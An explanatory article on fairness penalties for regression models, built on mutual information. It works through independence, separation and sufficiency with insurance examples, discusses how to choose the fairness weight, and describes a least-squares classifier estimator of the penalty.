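# Information-theoretic fairness penalties in regression: the trade-off with fit and the choice of penalty weight

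## Fairness between groups when the prediction is a number

Regression models predict a number, such as a price, a risk score or a loan amount. They are trained to minimize prediction error on past cases, which does not prevent their predictions from tracking a person's race, sex or age. One remedy is a fairness penalty, an extra term in the training goal that grows as the predictions reveal more about the group a person belongs to. Two natural choices for this term come from information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another. They are mutual information and conditional mutual information. A multiplier called the fairness weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error. Because raising the weight usually makes the predictions fairer but less accurate, someone has to choose how to balance the two.

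Deleting the group from the data does not stop predictions from differing between groups, because other columns carry much of the same information. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, describe an experiment by Calders and Verwer on census records. The task was to predict whether a person's income was high or low, and the sensitive attribute was gender. In the records, the share of men with a high income exceeded the share of women by 0.19. In a simple classifier's predictions the gap was 0.34, and it was still 0.28 after the researchers removed gender from the inputs.

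### Why acceptance rates and averages fall short

Suppose an insurer uses a model to set yearly car premiums. Let S be the model's prediction, which here fixes the premium, Y the true outcome, which is the cost of the driver's claims, and A the driver's group. If the insurer only accepted or refused people, an auditor could compare the share of each group it accepted. With premiums, every applicant gets a quote and hardly any two quotes are the same, so the auditor learns nothing from comparing the share of each group paying exactly £612.40. The auditor could instead compare the shares paying less than £600, but the result would depend on the cut-off, because groups with similar shares below £600 may have very different shares below £900. Credit limits raise the same difficulty.

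In practice people compare averages. *Discriminatory pricing*, by the British consumer charity Citizens Advice, put the gap in car insurance between people of colour and White people at perhaps £250 a year. Under a 2023 draft rule in Colorado, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), life insurers would compare how often they declined applicants from each group and how much they charged each group per $1,000 of cover. A statistical difference of 5% or more would oblige them to look for the variables behind it. Colorado had not adopted testing rules when insurers were preparing the reports due in December 2024, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*.

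Two groups of drivers can pay the same average insurance premium even when their individual premiums are distributed differently. Suppose every driver in one group pays £600, while in the other group half pay £300 and half pay £900. Both groups pay £600 on average, but anyone who knows a driver's premium can tell which group the driver belongs to, and half of the second group pays 50% more than anybody in the first. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) point out that measures built on averages can miss differences in the spread of predictions between groups, and that these differences can still do harm.

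### Independence, separation and sufficiency

A stricter test compares the whole distribution of predictions across groups. Most group-fairness measures are special cases or weaker versions of three criteria. Each criterion requires two variables to be statistically independent, sometimes given a third. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

Independence, S ⊥ A, holds when the prediction S carries no information about the group A. It protects people from group differences in what they are charged or offered, whatever the cause. It suits people who believe that the groups have an equal claim to the good in question, or that past injustice produced the differences in outcome. The main objection, raised by Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018) in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, is that independence rules out even a perfect model when outcomes differ between groups, because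 the model's predictions would differ too.

Separation, S ⊥ A | Y, compares only people with the same true outcome. Two drivers who will cost the insurer the same amount should face the same distribution of premiums whichever group they belong to, so the criterion protects a careful driver in a group with a bad record. It suits people who accept that outcomes justify different prices but do not want the model's mistakes to fall on one group. This distinction is central to the dispute over British car insurance. Citizens Advice compared prices alone. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later said that people in some areas with larger minority ethnic populations could be paying more, but in most cases because of higher claims costs (Croucher, 2025, *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*). A price gap fully explained by claims costs would violate independence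 but not separation.

Separation then depends on what Y measures. The glossary of the FCA's *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* distinguishes actual claims costs, which are money paid out, from expected claims costs, which are the output of the insurers' own models. Separation needs the actual costs, because holding the expected costs fixed would mean judging one model by another. Even a real outcome may be a distorted record of what people did or deserved, which is the standard complaint against separation. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that the psychologist Robert Thorndike raised a version of this complaint in 1971 against research on educational tests, which took the outcome to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

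Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S, compares people with the same prediction. If the model predicts £600 in claims for two drivers, their actual claims should follow the same distribution whatever their groups. A prediction then means the same thing for every group, which gives insurers, lenders and anyone else who acts on predictions a reason to want sufficiency. The worry about distorted outcomes applies here too, but the more common complaint is that requiring sufficiency changes little, because an accurate model tends to satisfy it anyway. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, found that plain linear regressions on their two real datasets already met it, so they left it out of their comparison of penalties. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, which is about classification, describe sufficiency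 as compatible with accuracy, whereas independence and separation generally reduce it. Except in special cases, the three criteria also conflict with one another.

### Entropy and mutual information

Real predictions never satisfy these conditions exactly, so a penalty needs a measure of how far they fail. Entropy is the starting point. The entropy of the group,

H(A) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a),

is the average uncertainty about which group a person belongs to, where the sum runs over the groups and P(a) is the share of people in group a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equal groups give ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and a population with only one group gives zero. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the group that remains, on average, once S is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

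I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for somebody who knows Y already: I(S;A|Y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|S,Y).

An example with eight drivers, treated as the whole population, shows the arithmetic. Premiums and claims costs are each either high or low.

| Claims cost (Y) | Premium (S) | Drivers in group 0 | Drivers in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 | 2 |
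| High | Low | 1 | 0 |
| Low | High | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 2 | 1 |

Each group has four drivers, so H(A) = 0.693 nats. Four drivers pay the high premium, three of them from group 1. The entropy of group membership among those four is −(¾ ln ¾ + ¼ ln ¼) = 0.562, and by symmetry it is the same among the four who pay the low premium. So H(A|S) = 0.562.

Now for the outcome. Two drivers in each group have high costs, so cost alone says nothing about group and H(A|Y) stays at 0.693. Cost and premium together say more. Six of the eight drivers sit in rows with a two-to-one split, where the entropy is 0.637, and the other two are alone in their rows, where it is zero. The average, H(A|S,Y), is 6/8 × 0.637 = 0.477. Subtraction gives the three quantities:

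- I(S;A) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats
- I(S;A|Y) = 0.693 − 0.477 = 0.216 nats
- I(Y;A|S) = 0.562 − 0.477 = 0.085 nats

The premium reveals more about a driver's group to somebody who knows the driver's costs than to somebody who does not. The two groups cost the same here, but the disparity between them is larger within each cost level than overall. Taking the outcome into account can therefore increase a disparity as well as excuse part of it.

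Suppose instead that every driver's cost matches the premium, high with high and low with low. I(S;A) is still 0.131, because the premiums are unchanged. But S and Y are now the same variable, so once one is known the other adds no information, and both conditional quantities are zero. This is the perfect predictor from the complaint against independence, and 0.131 measures how far it departs from independence.

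### When each quantity is zero

Each criterion holds exactly when its own quantity is zero: I(S;A) for independence, I(S;A|Y) for separation, I(Y;A|S) for sufficiency. To see why, write mutual information in its other standard form, as the average over the population of

ln [ P(s,a) / ( P(s) P(a) ) ].

If S and A are independent, the joint probability P(s,a) equals the product P(s)P(a) everywhere. Every ratio of the two is then 1 and every logarithm is 0, so their average, I(S;A), is 0. The converse needs Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The inverse ratio, P(s)P(a)/P(s,a), has an average of at most 1, so the average of its logarithm is at most 0. I(S;A) is the negative of that average, so it is at least 0. It equals 0 only if the ratio is the same everywhere, and the ratio must then be 1, which means S and A are independent.

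For separation, I(S;A|Y) is also an average, over the values of Y, of the mutual information between S and A among people who share that value. None of these terms can be negative, so the average is zero only if every term is zero, which means that S and A are independent at every level of the outcome (leaving aside values of Y that have probability zero). The same argument with S and Y exchanged covers sufficiency. The variables need not be discrete. For a premium on a continuous scale, a density and an integral replace the shares and the sum in the example, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) defines the separation violation as this same quantity for discrete, continuous or mixed variables.

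### Normalised versions

A figure of 0.131 nats is hard to judge alone. Where the groups are equal in size it is 19% of all there is to learn about group membership. If one group made up only a tenth of the population, H(A) would be 0.325 and the same figure would be 40%. Steinberg and colleagues therefore divide each quantity by the largest value it could take:

- independence: I(S;A) / H(A)
- separation: I(S;A|Y) / H(A|Y)
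- sufficiency: I(Y;A|S) / H(A|S)

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1. For independence, 1 means that the prediction identifies the group with certainty, as it did with the £300, £600 and £900 premiums, even though the averages were equal. For separation and sufficiency, 1 means that S and Y together identify the group with certainty. For the eight drivers, the ratios are 0.189 for independence, 0.311 for separation and 0.151 for sufficiency. If the divisor is zero, because Y or S alone already identifies the group, the ratio is undefined.

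The divisors H(A) and H(A|Y) are fixed by the population, so dividing by them only changes the scale. The divisor for sufficiency, H(A|S), depends on the model's predictions and changes during training, so the model with the lowest normalised sufficiency score need not have the lowest I(Y;A|S).

Steinberg and colleagues tested the measures on simulated regression data with 1,000 cases, outcomes spread evenly between −10 and 10, and about 70% of cases in one group. When the predictions had the same average in both groups but a different spread, the scores for independence, separation and sufficiency were 0.082, 0.324 and 0.258. When the researchers shifted one group's outcomes and left the predictions unchanged, independence was about zero and separation was 0.841. In a control run with no group difference, all three scores were slightly negative, within 0.006 of zero. True mutual information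 cannot be negative, so these are small estimation errors. Estimation errors can be much larger, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) found regression cases in which two estimators' results were negatively correlated.

### Cross-validation

The simulated scores came from 10-fold cross-validation, a standard way to avoid testing a model on the cases it was trained on. The analyst splits the data at random into k parts of roughly equal size, called folds, then trains the model on all but one and predicts the cases in the remaining fold. The analyst repeats this for each fold, so every case gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. The average squared error of these predictions estimates how well the method would do on new people. To choose a setting, such as the strength of a penalty, the analyst runs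 the whole procedure once for each candidate value, compares the results, and trains a final model on all the data with the best value. The analyst must decide what counts as best, since cross-validation can estimate held-out prediction error and held-out fairness equally well. In their experiments for *Fast Fair Regression*, Steinberg and colleagues used five folds and measured both on the held-out data.

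### Where the idea came from

These criteria predate their use in machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists began to ask whether educational and employment tests were biased, framing the question in terms of regression. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if the common regression line consistently underpredicts its members' later performance from their test scores. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted the grades of Black students.

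In 1971 Richard Darlington restated the competing proposals as correlations. Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and outcome is 0.5. Darlington's counterpart of sufficiency then requires a correlation between score and group of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. His counterpart of separation requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and his counterpart of independence requires zero. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that these match the modern criteria only when the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. A variable that only records which of two groups a person belongs to cannot be normally distributed, and a correlation, like a difference in averages, does not capture differences in spread. Mutual information does not require normality, but it is much harder to estimate.

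Darlington also proposed picking the test whose scores correlate best with Y − kA, where k is the value the decision-maker places on group membership. k is an early form of the fairness weight, and Darlington treated choosing it as a matter of policy. Research on such criteria largely stopped after 1976, without agreement on which to use.

Kamishima and colleagues introduced an information-theoretic penalty in 2012. Their "prejudice remover" adds the mutual information between the predicted class and the sensitive attribute to the training loss of logistic regression, a classifier, alongside the usual penalty on large coefficients. They normalised the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies, √(H(S)H(A)) in the notation used here, so their figures are not comparable with those above. That divisor does not carry over to regression, because the entropy of a continuous prediction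 can be negative. More recently, *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the approach to classification with more than two classes and to people who belong to several groups at once.

*Prediction with Model-Based Neutrality* (Fukuchi, Kamishima and Sakuma, 2015) applied the idea to linear regression as η-neutrality, a condition equivalent to independence. Ghassami and colleagues (2018) addressed separation. Their method compresses a person's data into a new variable U that keeps as much information about Y as possible, with upper limits on I(A;U|Y) and on how much information U retains about the original data. They gave an algorithm and proved that it converges for small fairness weights, but did not test it on real data.

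The two Gradient Institute papers of 2020 covered all three criteria for regression. The first paper's measures need only predictions, outcomes and group labels, so they can be used to audit any model. That paper left training to future work. According to Gradient Institute's announcement, *Fast methods for fair regression* (February 2020), the second paper checked the measures against slower reference methods and adapted them to adjust a model's predictions. Both papers assume that the sensitive attribute is a category. *FairReweighing* (2025) proposes a different regression estimator for continuous attributes, such as age in years.

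## Writing the objective: fit, parameter penalty and fairness penalty

A linear regression predicts each person's outcome as a weighted sum of that person's recorded characteristics:

s = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ.

For a car insurer, the x's might be a driver's age, annual mileage and postcode area. Training means finding the coefficients θ that minimise a quantity called the objective.

### The three terms

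The objective that Steinberg and colleagues use for regression has the form

fitting loss + λ × parameter penalty + γ × fairness penalty.

For a linear model with squared error, this becomes

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ Σ θⱼ² + γF,

where the first sum runs over the n people in the training data, the second runs over the coefficients, and F is one of the three penalties derived below. The intercept θ₀ usually stays out of the second sum, so that the model can always predict the average outcome.

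With many columns and few people, the coefficients that fit the training data best partly fit its noise. A positive λ keeps them small, which makes predictions for new people more accurate, and the best λ normally falls towards zero as the data grow. More data does not remove the need for γ. An insurer with records on ten million drivers could do without λ, but with γ at zero its predictions would still vary with the group wherever that helps to predict claims. An analyst can therefore use held-out prediction error to justify a positive λ, but usually not a positive γ.

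Papers use different letters for the penalty weights. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses λ for the fairness penalty and γ for the parameter penalty, the reverse of the usage here. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) does the same, with a separate fairness weight for each group.

### From mutual information to a penalty

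Training only compares sets of coefficients, so the objective can omit any part of the mutual information that is the same for every model. For independence, I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S), and H(A) depends only on the sizes of the groups. Dropping it leaves −H(A|S), and minimising that makes the group as uncertain as possible given the prediction.

For separation, I(S;A|Y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|Y,S). The first term does not depend on the predictions S, so we can drop it and use −H(A|Y,S) as the penalty. For sufficiency, I(Y;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|Y,S). Both terms depend on S, so the penalty must include both.

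The table gives the penalties for the eight drivers in the earlier example, where the entropies were H(A) = H(A|Y) = 0.693, H(A|S) = 0.562 and H(A|Y,S) = 0.477 nats.

| Criterion | Penalty F | Value for the eight drivers | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −H(A\|S) | −0.562 | −H(A) = −0.693 |
| Separation | −H(A\|Y,S) | −0.477 | −H(A\|Y) = −0.693 |
| Sufficiency | H(A\|S) − H(A\|Y,S) | 0.085 | 0 |

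The independence and separation penalties, −H(A|S) and −H(A|Y,S), are never positive because the entropy of a category is never below zero. Mutual information is never negative either, so H(A|S) is at most H(A) and H(A|Y,S) is at most H(A|Y). The lowest possible penalties are therefore −H(A) and −H(A|Y), and each is reached exactly when its criterion holds. A negative number in a training log is normal, and zero is the worst result, since it means that the group can be determined with certainty from the prediction (or, for separation, from the prediction and outcome together). Adding H(A) to the independence penalty, or H(A|Y) to the separation penalty, gives the mutual information. In practice, the entropies are estimated using a classifier that guesses the group.

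The sufficiency penalty equals the separation penalty minus the independence penalty: −0.477 + 0.562 = 0.085. Because the independence penalty is subtracted, a model can lower its sufficiency penalty by revealing more about the group.

### Trivial and misleading optima

For the eight drivers, a high claim costs £900 and a low claim costs £300. The model has one input, an area rating, which is high for the four drivers who paid the high premium before and low for the other four. Three of the drivers with a high rating have £900 claims and one has a £300 claim, so least squares predicts their average, £750. It predicts £450 for the other four. The mean squared error is 67,500 squared pounds, and I(S;A) is still 0.131 nats.

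A model that charges everybody £600 has a mean squared error of 90,000, which is the variance of the claims costs. It satisfies both independence and separation, because a premium that never varies carries no information. Berk and colleagues point out that any constant prediction also minimises their own penalties, and they describe raising the fairness weight as moving from an unfair model with the least error to a constant one that is "perfectly fair but trivial". A model that uses only information unrelated to the group also minimises the fairness penalty. Among the models that do so, the fitting loss selects the one that predicts best.

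Giving everyone the same prediction satisfies sufficiency only if the groups have the same distribution of outcomes, because I(Y;A|S) then reduces to I(Y;A). A prediction that identifies the group always satisfies sufficiency. Suppose the insurer adds group membership to the inputs and gives it a coefficient of one penny. Drivers in group 0 pay £750.00 or £450.00, and drivers in group 1 pay £750.01 or £450.01. The prediction error hardly changes, but anyone who sees a premium now knows the driver's group. H(A|S) and H(A|Y,S) are therefore both zero, and the sufficiency penalty falls from 0.085 to 0. The independence violation rises from 0.131 to 0.693, the largest value it can take. If inputs varied continuously, premiums from the two groups would overlap and a penny would reveal much less, but the incentive to reveal the group would remain.

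The penny example works because mutual information depends on which predictions can be told apart, not on how far apart they are. Any one-to-one change to the predictions leaves all three quantities unchanged. Premiums of £750 and £450, £675 and £525, or £601 and £599 all give 0.131 nats in the single-input model, although the difference between the two premiums falls from £300 to £2. This is a serious limitation for anyone concerned mainly with how much a group overpays. Sufficiency has a similar limitation. If a prediction satisfies it, so does half that prediction, and only the fitting loss keeps premiums at the right level.

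Rescaling also explains why λ cannot replace γ. Raising λ pulls the two premiums towards £600 but never makes them equal, so the violation stays at 0.131. With several inputs, raising λ may also change the relative sizes of the coefficients, which can increase or decrease the violation. The fairness penalty acts on those relative sizes and can, for example, cut the weight on postcode compared with the weight on mileage. With only one input, there are no relative sizes to change. The exact violation is then the same at every slope except zero, so the penalty gives a gradient-based optimiser no guidance, however large γ is.

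Shrinking the predictions can lower the estimated fairness penalty without lowering the true violation. This can happen with Steinberg and colleagues' classifier because the penalty on its own coefficients makes a faint signal harder for it to use.

The penalties of Berk and colleagues do depend on how far apart the predictions are. Their "individual" penalty squares the difference between the two predictions for every pair with one person from each group, and gives most weight to pairs with similar outcomes. Halving the distance between all predictions cuts this penalty by three quarters, so raising the fairness weight moves the model smoothly toward a constant prediction.

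### The fairness weight as a price

An insurer could instead state its fairness requirement as a limit. If L is the fitting loss plus the parameter penalty, and V is the violation in nats, the constrained problem is to minimise L while keeping V at or below a level ε. The penalised problem is to minimise L + γV, which has the same solution as minimising L + γF, because V and F differ only by a constant.

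Suppose the coefficients θ* minimise L + γV. Then every other choice θ satisfies

L(θ) − L(θ*) ≥ γ [V(θ*) − V(θ)].

Any model that lowers the violation further raises the loss by at least γ for each nat it removes. So γ is the largest increase in error the analyst will accept per nat removed. At γ = 172,000 squared pounds per nat, the analyst would accept an increase of up to 1,720 squared pounds in mean squared error to remove 0.01 nats.

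The inequality also implies that no model with a violation of V(θ*) or less has a smaller loss than θ*, so θ* also solves the constrained problem with ε = V(θ*). Adding the inequalities for two different fairness weights shows that the larger weight never produces the larger violation. This second result holds on the training data when λ is fixed and the optimiser finds the true minimum. A larger violation at a larger weight is a sign that one of these conditions has failed.

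Where the best attainable loss changes smoothly with ε, γ is the rate at which that loss falls as the limit loosens. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, or dual price. LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a chapter on optimisation software, defines the dual price in the same way.

Going from a limit to a weight is less reliable than going from a weight to a limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that a suitable weight exists when the loss and the violation are both convex and the constrained problem has a multiplier. A convex function's value halfway between two sets of coefficients is never above the average of its values at those two sets. Squared error is convex, but mutual information is not. In the single-input model, the violation is 0.131 at the full slope and 0 at a slope of zero. Convexity would require it to be at most 0.065 at half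 the slope, but it is also 0.131 there.

Without convexity, a small change in the weight can make the solution jump past the desired level. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. With a weight below 1 on sin x, the penalised solution is x = π/2, where sin x is 1. With a weight above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0. No weight gives a solution in between, although the constrained problem has one for every limit between 0 and 1.

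They also ran a classification experiment in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have included a weight that met the target. They advise using a constraint when the limit is non-negotiable and a penalty when fairness is one preference among several, with no clear threshold.

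### Why γ has no universal scale

The size of γ depends on the units used to measure fit and the fairness penalty. Suppose the insurer of the eight drivers must choose between the regression, with premiums of £750 and £450, and a flat premium of £600. The flat premium adds 22,500 to the mean squared error and reduces the fairness penalty by 0.131 nats, so the objective favours it when γ exceeds 22,500 / 0.131, or about 172,000. This threshold varies across the conventions in the table below, although the choice is the same under all of them.

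| How the analyst writes the objective | γ above which the flat premium wins |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error in pounds, penalty in nats | 172,000 |
| The same, in pence | 1,720,000,000 |
| Squared errors summed over the eight drivers, in pounds | 1,380,000 |
| Mean squared error in pounds, penalty divided by H(A) | 119,000 |
| Mean squared error after scaling costs to variance 1 | 1.91 |

The last convention, scaling the outcome to a mean of zero and a variance of one, is the easiest to interpret. Berk and colleagues use it for their real-valued outcomes. The mean squared error is then the share of the outcome's variance that the model leaves unexplained, so a γ of 1.91 means giving up 1.9 percentage points of explained variance to remove 0.01 nats.

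Published objectives differ on whether to average or sum the losses. Steinberg and colleagues average them. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* sums the squared errors but builds its fairness term from group averages, and Monnier and colleagues, working on classification, add mutual information to a summed loss. With a summed loss, the same γ has less effect as the dataset grows. Its effect changes even within one study, because five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80% of the data, which makes a given γ 25% stronger, relative to the average loss, than in the final fit.

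A weight that suits one fairness criterion also may not suit another. On census data, Monnier and colleagues looked for the weight that brought differences between subgroups below 0.2. They needed a weight of about 0.16 for rates of positive predictions (the classification form of independence), and about 12.6, roughly 80 times as much, for the same rates among people whose true outcome was positive (one half of separation). They caution that raw mutual information values for different fairness notions are not on a common scale.

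*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* tries to remove the problem by balancing gradients. The method replaces γ with a mixing weight between 0 and 1, written ω here to keep it apart from λ. At each training step the program measures how strongly each term responds to small changes in the network's last hidden layer, by taking the average length of the gradient there. It then divides each term by its own gradient length and minimises

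(1 − ω) × fitting loss / g_fit + ω × fairness penalty / g_fair,

treating the two lengths, g_fit and g_fair, as constants for that step. If the outcome changes from pounds to pence, the loss and its gradient grow by the same factor and the ratio stays put. The same cancellation takes care of sums, averages and fixed divisors such as H(A). At ω = 0.5 the two terms pull equally hard.

The paper tested this on classification. In a task with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, the unbalanced penalty produced only models with little predictive power, while the balanced one covered a much wider range of trade-offs. Linear regression has no hidden layer, but an analyst could take the gradients with respect to the predictions instead.

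Balancing gives up the fixed price. Dividing the whole expression by the factor on the fitting loss shows that each step uses an implied fairness weight of

γ = [ω / (1 − ω)] × (g_fit / g_fair).

As training brings the violation close to its minimum, g_fair tends to shrink, so the implied increase in error accepted for each nat of reduction in the violation grows. A mixing weight of 0.5 therefore does not specify a particular trade-off between error and fairness, and the analyst still has to train the model to find out what trade-off it gives.

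The effect of ω is also uneven near the top of its scale. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the paper reports how often the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.920 at ω = 0.5, 0.909 at 0.8 and 0.894 at 0.9, but fell to 0.500 at ω = 1, where the objective no longer includes the fitting loss and an uninformative prediction is enough to minimise it.

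### Which data the objective needs

To compute the objective, the analyst needs each training case's inputs, outcome and group, but the group does not have to be one of the inputs. Berk and colleagues describe a "single model" setting in which the regression uses every column except the sensitive one, while the fairness penalty uses the sensitive column to measure how the predictions differ. After training, the insurer can price a new driver without knowing the driver's group.

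This matters where the law restricts which variables may be used to set a price. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, note that using gender as an input to an insurance price is illegal in the European Union. Their penalty, which targets independence with a different measure of dependence, needs gender in the training data but not in the pricing formula.

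Keeping the group out of the inputs limits what the model can do. A linear model that includes the group can close a gap in average premiums with a flat discount for one group, but such a law forbids this explicit difference in treatment. Without the group as an input, the model can only change how much it relies on postcode, mileage and the other inputs, and it loses some of their predictive value where they predict both claims and group. An insurer that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity cannot compute the penalty for ethnicity, even if it does not intend to use ethnicity to set prices.

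## Estimating the fairness penalty at every training step

The independence penalty, −H(A|S), depends on P(a|s), the probability that a person whose prediction is s belongs to group a. Counting was enough to find these probabilities for the eight drivers, because four of them shared each premium, but in real data hardly any two premiums are the same. The probabilities therefore have to come from a statistical model, which has to be updated as the predictions change at every step of training.

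### Replacing densities with a classifier

The obvious method would estimate how densely premiums cluster at each price in each group, then compare the groups. Steinberg and colleagues avoid densities by rewriting the ratio inside the mutual information. Since P(s,a) = P(s)P(a|s),

I(S;A) = average of ln [ P(a|s) / P(a) ].

P(a|s) is what a probabilistic classifier estimates if it takes the prediction as its input and the group as its label. Write ρ(a|s) for the classifier's estimate, and let an average over the n people in the data stand in for the average over the population. The penalties become:

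- independence: F = (1/n) Σ ln ρ(aᵢ|sᵢ)
- separation: F = (1/n) Σ ln ρ(aᵢ|sᵢ,yᵢ)
- sufficiency: the separation penalty minus the independence penalty

Here aᵢ is person i's true group, so the independence and separation penalties are the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to people's true groups. Both penalties rise as the classifier gets better at identifying those groups.

For the eight drivers, a perfect classifier gives group 1 a probability of ¾ at the high premium and ¼ at the low one. It therefore gives the true group a probability of ¾ for six drivers and ¼ for the other two. The average log probability, (6 ln ¾ + 2 ln ¼)/8, is −0.562, the same value as before.

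In their first paper, Steinberg and colleagues also used the classifier's probabilities to estimate the average ratio of the two groups' densities, without taking logarithms. They found this less robust. A single person whose probability in the denominator is close to zero can dominate the average, and unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out.

### The algorithm, step by step

Every time the optimiser changes the regression coefficients θ, the predictions change and the classifier trained on them must be retrained. Logistic regression, the usual choice of classifier, has no formula for its best weights, so using it would require a second optimisation inside every step of the first. Steinberg and colleagues instead use a least-squares classifier, whose best weights can be calculated directly from a formula.

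1. Predict every person's outcome with the current coefficients: sᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ).
2. Form the classifier's inputs, zᵢ = [1, sᵢ] for independence or zᵢ = [1, sᵢ, yᵢ] for separation. Sufficiency needs one classifier of each kind.
3. Expand each zᵢ into a list of D features, φ(zᵢ), known as the basis, and regress group membership on them. If row i of the matrix Φ holds person i's features, and row i of the matrix G has a 1 in the column for that person's group and 0 elsewhere, the weights are Ψᵀ = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ΦᵀG. The small number κ penalises large weights.
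4. Turn the fitted values into probabilities. If t_a is the fitted value for group a, then ρ(a|z) = softplus(t_a) / Σₖ softplus(tₖ), where softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^{βt})/β.
5. Average the logarithms of the probabilities for people's true groups, multiply by γ, and add the fitting loss and the parameter penalty.
6. Differentiate the total with respect to θ and update θ with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective. Then return to step 1.

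Least squares can estimate a probability because the average of a 0/1 variable is the share of ones. But fitted values can fall below 0 or above 1, so step 4 is necessary. The original version of this classifier replaced negative values with zero. The logarithm of zero would make the penalty infinite, and the optimiser would get no gradient where the function is flat. Softplus is a smooth version that is always positive and approaches the original as β grows.

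The eight drivers illustrate the effect of smoothing when β = 10, κ = 0 and there are no features beyond the inputs themselves. For independence, the regression in step 3 fits ¾ and ¼ exactly, and the penalty is still −0.562 after smoothing. For separation, the regression also fits every combination of cost and premium exactly, including those of the two drivers whose group is certain. But softplus cannot return a probability of 1 for those two drivers and gives them 0.935. The penalty is therefore −0.494 instead of the true −0.477, and the estimated violation is 0.199 nats instead of 0.216.

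The closed form in step 3 saves time. With two inputs and all their squares and products, D is 6, so the program solves a six-by-six system of equations regardless of the number of drivers. Only the time needed to compute the sums in the matrix grows with the data, in proportion to n.

Fitting the classifier by least squares also makes the gradient easy to compute. Changing θ alters the penalty by changing both the predictions that go into the classifier and the classifier's weights. Because the weights are an explicit formula in the predictions, automatic differentiation accounts for both effects. If the classifier were a logistic regression that maximised the average log-probability exactly, the second effect would vanish, since a small change in the weights doesn't affect that average to first order at its maximum. Least squares minimises a different quantity, so an implementation that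 treats the weights Ψ as constant computes the wrong gradient.

Steinberg and colleagues also tried logistic regression inside the penalty, refitting it at every evaluation. On their two real datasets it gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but took much longer.

### What the choice of basis leaves out

Suppose two groups are equal in size. Predictions in group 0 are −1 or +1, equally often, and predictions in group 1 are −2 or +2, equally often. Anyone who sees the prediction knows the group, so I(S;A) is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the largest possible value.

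A classifier with the features 1 and s detects none of this. Both groups have an average prediction of zero, so the regression line of group membership on s is flat. Everyone gets a probability of ½, the penalty is ln ½ = −0.693, and the estimated violation is zero. If s² is added as a feature, least squares finds the formula (s² − 1)/3, which equals 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1. Without smoothing, the estimate would then rise to the full 0.693 nats. Smoothing lowers it to 0.686 at β = 100, 0.626 at β = 10 and only 0.269 at β = 1.

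More generally, when κ is zero, a least-squares classifier gives everyone the same probabilities whenever each feature in its basis has the same average in every group. With a linear basis, the independence penalty therefore compares only average predictions, a limitation that mutual information was meant to avoid. A quadratic basis also compares the average squares, and so the spread, but it can still miss a violation. If group 0's predictions are split evenly between +1 and −1, while half of group 1's are 0 and the rest are split evenly between +√2 and −√2, both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The quadratic classifier's estimate of the penalty is then zero, although the prediction again identifies the group with certainty.

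Steinberg and colleagues tried both a linear and a quadratic basis. The linear basis performed badly on their crime data, which they attribute to bias in its entropy estimates, but was mostly adequate on their law school data. The quadratic basis takes little more computation, so there is rarely a good reason to use the linear one.

### Which way the error goes

The linear classifier's mistake was to understate the violation. For independence, every imperfect classifier does so in the population. Let D_S be the average over people of

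Σ P(a|s) ln [ P(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ],

where the sum runs over the groups. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. By the same argument from Jensen's inequality that applied to mutual information, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the classifier is exactly right. The average of ln ρ(a|s) equals −H(A|S) − D_S, so

estimated I(S;A) = true I(S;A) − D_S.

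Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, credit this lower bound to Barber and Agakov.

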